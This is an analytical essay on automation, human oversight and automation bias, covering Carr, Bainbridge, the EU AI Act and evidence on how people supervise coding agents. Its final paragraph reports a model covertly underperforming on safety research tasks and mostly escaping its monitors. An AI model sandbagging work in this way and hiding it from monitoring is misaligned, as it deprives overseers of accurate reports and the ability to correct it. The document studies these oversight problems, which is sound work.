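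Each time an adaptive system changes the level of automation, the person has to work out again who is doing what. *What to Automate* (2013) warns that these changes can temporarily lower the operator's performance, and Calefato, Montanari and Tesauri add in *The Adaptive Automation Design* that a badly designed adaptive system can do worse than full manual control. So to find out a system's effects, designers need to test the person and the machine together, as Dekker and Woods would want, instead of adding up what each can do alone.

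### Who decides when to switch?

Billings wanted to keep the pilot in command, but a computer that decides when to hand over control takes away some of the pilot's authority. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings arguing that it is wrong to hold people responsible for something they lack full authority over. Handing over control at irregular intervals, as Carr suggests, makes the conflict worse because Billings also wanted automation to be predictable.

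In favor of letting the computer decide, Calefato and colleagues note that people who need help may be too busy to ask for it or may not realize they need it. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When the ground-proximity alarm sounded, the pilots tried to climb at full thrust, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract them could have prevented the crash. It's hard to see this as a loss of authority, because it would have helped the pilots do what they were already trying to do.

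The case is less clear when the computer acts on a guess about the pilot's mental state. In experiments Johnson cites, people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident when they controlled the switching themselves. Johnson recommends a compromise in which the computer can start a change but explains why, and the person can quickly reverse it. A similar rule would make Carr's handovers more acceptable to Billings. The timing could stay irregular as long as the software always announced a handover, made it only in a quiet phase and let the pilot refuse, though an override helps only if the pilot has time to use it.

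### Ease and difficulty

Bulajewski, a user experience designer, objects that most people in that profession already call their work human-centered and mean nearly the opposite of what Carr means by the term. They want technology to adapt to people, so they remove obstacles between users and their goals. Carr wants users to face challenges and learn from failure. He offers video games as a model, describing the satisfaction of completing a mission in Red Dead Redemption after many attempts. Bulajewski replies that games are a special case. A driver wants to get somewhere, and a designer can help by making the trip easier, but a game without obstacles leaves the player nothing to do.

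On this view, Carr is defending one ideal of human life against another. Designers who make software easy to use disagree with him about what is good for people, but don't despise them. Bulajewski quotes Woods's remark that "the road to technology-centered systems is paved with human-centered intentions".

Carr has a good reply for cases where people must take over from a failed machine. A pilot's goal is to land safely even when the autopilot fails, and practice makes that more likely. Passengers have reason to want a practiced pilot whether or not they share Carr's view of the good life.

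The reply doesn't extend to someone using GPS to get to a restaurant, who loses little if their map-reading skills fade. Here Carr has to argue that effort is good for people even when they would rather avoid it, and Bulajewski is right that this is a claim about values. MIT Technology Review adds that fulfillment depends more on how people approach their work than on the tools they use. Designers could leave the choice to users, for example with a spell-checker that lets writers try to correct a mistake before it shows them the answer, but most users might turn the feature off.

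### Who pays for the practice?

In his Atlantic essay, Carr wrote that "learning requires inefficiency" because almost anything that builds expertise slows work and lowers productivity. He expected that businesses would rarely accept this tradeoff, and individuals also tend to choose software that makes their work easier. A year later, in *Automation Makes Us Dumber*, he wrote that more humane automation needs no technical breakthrough, only "a shift in priorities", but he did not explain why firms would make that shift.

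Some companies have a reason to resist human-centered automation. Bulajewski reports that Carr recognizes companies can profit from simpler jobs and smaller workforces, and a better design philosophy won't remove that incentive. A firm that slows its work to train people also bears the cost immediately, while the benefit comes years later and may go to another employer. MIT Technology Review complains that Carr nevertheless looks mainly to individual choices with few wider consequences, such as an architect's decision to sketch on paper.

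Aviation has better prospects, because crashes are very costly and a regulator can press every airline to act at once, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it urged more manual flying. Manual practice may also take little time. In the 1996 experiment, ten minutes of manual work in an hour and a half were enough to improve monitoring. But none of Johnson's 35 studies measured how much practice it takes to preserve a skill for years, so a manager who wanted to follow Carr's advice could estimate the time lost to practice but not how much skill it would preserve.

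## Should people stay in the loop when the machine is an AI?

A company could avoid paying for practice by removing the person. In his Atlantic essay, Carr discusses two people who favor this. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, responded to the link between automation and pilot error by calling for a fully autonomous autopilot: "Human pilots should not be flying planes in the long run." Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor, expects health care to improve greatly once medical software, which he calls "Doctor Algorithm", replaces primary-care doctors instead of assisting them.

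Kelly and Khosla can use much of Carr's evidence. If people monitor machines badly and take over clumsily, designers could improve the handover or get rid of it. In both 2009 crashes, the pilot made the fatal mistake after the autopilot disconnected, so Kelly could cite the crashes as reasons to build an autopilot that never hands over control.

Carr replies that every machine will sooner or later break down or meet circumstances its designers never anticipated. As systems come to depend on more algorithms, databases and sensors, they have more ways to fail, and the failures become harder to detect. This is true, but Kelly's argument requires only that a machine do less harm alone than with a person in the loop, and Carr doesn't make that comparison.

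### Bainbridge's ironies

Carr also relies on a classic paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial plants. She writes that designers who think operators are unreliable try to eliminate them, but still leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate, which usually include taking over when something goes wrong.

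Someone who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, because the plant is behaving abnormally. But manual skills fade without use, and people learn to diagnose faults only by practicing and seeing the results. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant's behavior, but an operator responding to an alarm may have to act at once. She also worried that operators at the time were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

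Companies also ask an operator to monitor a computer that they installed because it does the job better than the operator. The operator can't follow the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that the operator has "an impossible task" if the company automated the decisions because human judgment wasn't good enough.

This is a strong argument against automating most of a job and leaving a person responsible for the rest. It is a weaker reply to Kelly, who doesn't want a person in that position at all. Bainbridge herself favored automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and an automatic response where a failure unfolds within seconds. People have a role when a failure is slower and the system can't simply stop, as with an aircraft, but they need frequent practice in a simulator. Bainbridge's final irony is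 that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

### How much does a watcher add?

Suppose 100 faults occur and a machine catches 88 of them. In the 1993 flight simulation, some people caught 33% of the faults the software missed and others caught 82%. The table applies those rates to this machine and to a better one.

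| Faults missed out of 100 | Machine catches 88 | Machine catches 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches | 12 | 1 |
| An inattentive person catches 33% of the rest | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| An attentive person catches 82% of the rest | 2.2 | 0.2 |

Carr has a good case with the weaker machine, because keeping the person attentive prevents about six missed faults. But the better machine alone misses only one fault, fewer than the weaker machine and an attentive person miss together. With the better machine, attention prevents only about half a missed fault in every 100, while keeping someone attentive may take as much effort as before.

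The calculation treats all faults as equally harmful, although a single rare fault might destroy an aircraft. It also assumes the amount of work stays the same. If the company used the better machine for twelve times as much work, it would face 1,200 faults, and an inattentive person would again miss about eight.

The detection rates might not stay the same either. Bainbridge argued that operators stop monitoring effectively when a system has worked acceptably for a long time, so people might catch fewer than 33% of a very reliable machine's faults. People may also struggle with the same faults as the machine, for example because both rely on the same broken sensor. In that case a second check would add less than the table shows.

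### What European law asks of overseers

Lawmakers in the European Union have chosen to keep people involved. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning that people must be able to monitor a system and correct, override or stop it. High-risk systems include safety components of some products and AI used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that overseers can:

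- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Lawmakers postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

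Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt it will reduce that bias much. Providers have to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the bias arises in the organizations that use the system and depends partly on conditions there. A regulator would also struggle to prove that someone had relied on the AI too much, because for many decisions nobody can establish what the right answer was. Awareness may not be enough either, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

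Ben Green, whom Laux and Ruschemeier cite, makes a more basic objection. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate without correcting them. Green says they provide "a false sense of security", the same phrase Carr uses for people at their screens. Spatola's *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) finds that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States.

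Green's objection doesn't support Khosla's position, because removing the reviewer doesn't fix a faulty algorithm. It does suggest that an agency should have to show that its reviewers catch errors before it counts human review as a safeguard. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", but sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch.

### How people supervise coding agents

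Some of the best recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, including sessions with the company's own agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the periods from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

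Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. That is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people stop paying attention as they get used to a machine. But the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many errors they missed. Anthropic also found that when other companies built agents with its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where errors are probably harder to spot.

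*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic measured how well people detect errors. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on code with an AI agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one of the agent's permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

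These results let us repeat the calculation above with real data. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%. A person reviewing the commands the check let through would therefore have reduced the misses from about 11 in 100 to between 10 and 11 in 100. The testers did worse on the commands the check missed than on the whole set, which suggests that people and software find some of the same commands hard to judge. The exact rate is uncertain because it is based on only six refusals.

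Anthropic was testing its own product to justify a new default setting, and the testers weren't risking their own projects. In a blog post about the results, the software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests tire people out (Willison, 2026). But he points out that the check still lets 11% through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

The experiment favors the machine for routine permission requests. But people seem to behave differently when they face a more meaningful decision. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't show that their judgment is sound, since they may reject good plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

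Projects seem to accept many AI-written code changes without human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent-written changes that projects accepted in May and early June 2026, and found no human reviewer on record for 44.3% of them. Someone may still have read those changes without leaving a record.

Reviewers also face much larger pieces of work than they did until recently. The research group METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a person up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Checking is usually faster than doing the work, but a reviewer with one hour would have to check a 27-hour task 27 times as fast as a person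 could do it. And since the model fails half the time on tasks of this length, the reviewer can't assume that the result is sound.

The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. Models did worse on work that depended on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. For now, people may add more by deciding which work is worth doing than by approving each step.

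### Carr's measures for reviewing AI

Carr proposed his measures for pilots, doctors and other people who worked with the software of the time. The right-hand column extends them to people who review an AI's work. These extensions are inferences, not Carr's proposals.

| Carr's measure | Possible use in reviewing AI |
|---|---|
| Hand control back at irregular intervals | Have reviewers do some whole tasks themselves, without a fixed schedule |
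| Limit what the software does | Let the AI propose plans, but have a person choose among them |
| Build practice into the software | Show reviewers known errors among the real work, and tell them afterwards which ones they missed |
| Give tactile feedback | Show the AI's assumptions, sources and doubts while it works |
| Have software critique a decision after the person makes it | Have reviewers record their verdict before they see the AI's |

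The last measure needs the least adaptation. A hospital could have radiologists read each scan before they see the AI's reading. But reading every scan without help takes time, and the hospital may have bought the AI to save that time.

Planted errors need more care, because Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would make operators distrust it. Anthropic's experiment suggests a way around this, because it changed only the text of the request and never ran anything dangerous. If an employer announced the practice in advance and identified each planted error afterwards, reviewers would know not to count it against the AI. Nobody has shown that this would keep them attentive for months.

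In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for keeping people involved. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think that too much AI research aims to replace people and too little aims to help them work with AI. They propose "white box" agents, which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that people could work with the intermediate steps as well as the final output.

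To build such agents, developers need records of how people do their work. Programmers have published huge numbers of these records, but lawyers and doctors have nothing comparable. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that coding agents produced finished programs without any readable code. They think coding agents of that kind would replace engineers rather than extend their abilities.

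This research agenda goes further than Carr did in explaining what designers would have to build, but it doesn't yet show that white box agents improve oversight. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies could also use the same records to train agents that replace people. Making a step visible also doesn't guarantee that anyone will think about it. Bainbridge observed that operators who had to keep a log could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

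Making the work easier to follow may also slow it down. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. So companies would face the same trade-off that Carr described for learning.

### Proof instead of watching

Another way around Bainbridge's "impossible task" is to have a computer do the checking. In a computer-checked proof, a person or an AI writes every step of an argument in a formal language, and a separate program accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof or stay alert while reading it.

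Suppose an AI writes software that pays a company's invoices. A reviewer can read the code and test it on some examples, but a proof can establish that the software will never pay the same invoice twice, whatever invoices arrive. Kelly and Khosla could fairly say that such a proof is better than having a person watch the software.

With formal verification, people still have to decide what to prove and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Software proven never to pay an invoice twice might still pay a fraudulent one. Choosing the right requirements takes knowledge of how payments go wrong, which people may not acquire if they have never handled any, so Carr's concern about skill still applies. For some decisions, such as whether to grant someone asylum, nobody can write a complete formal definition of the right answer.

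Neither proof nor Carr's measures fully address a machine that hides how well it could have done. The experiments Carr relies on studied accidental faults. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it presented it as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. A reviewer who knows how often a model fails on ordinary tasks therefore can't assume it will fail at the same rate on others. A proof could confirm that the work meets its stated requirements, but not that the model did as well as it could.
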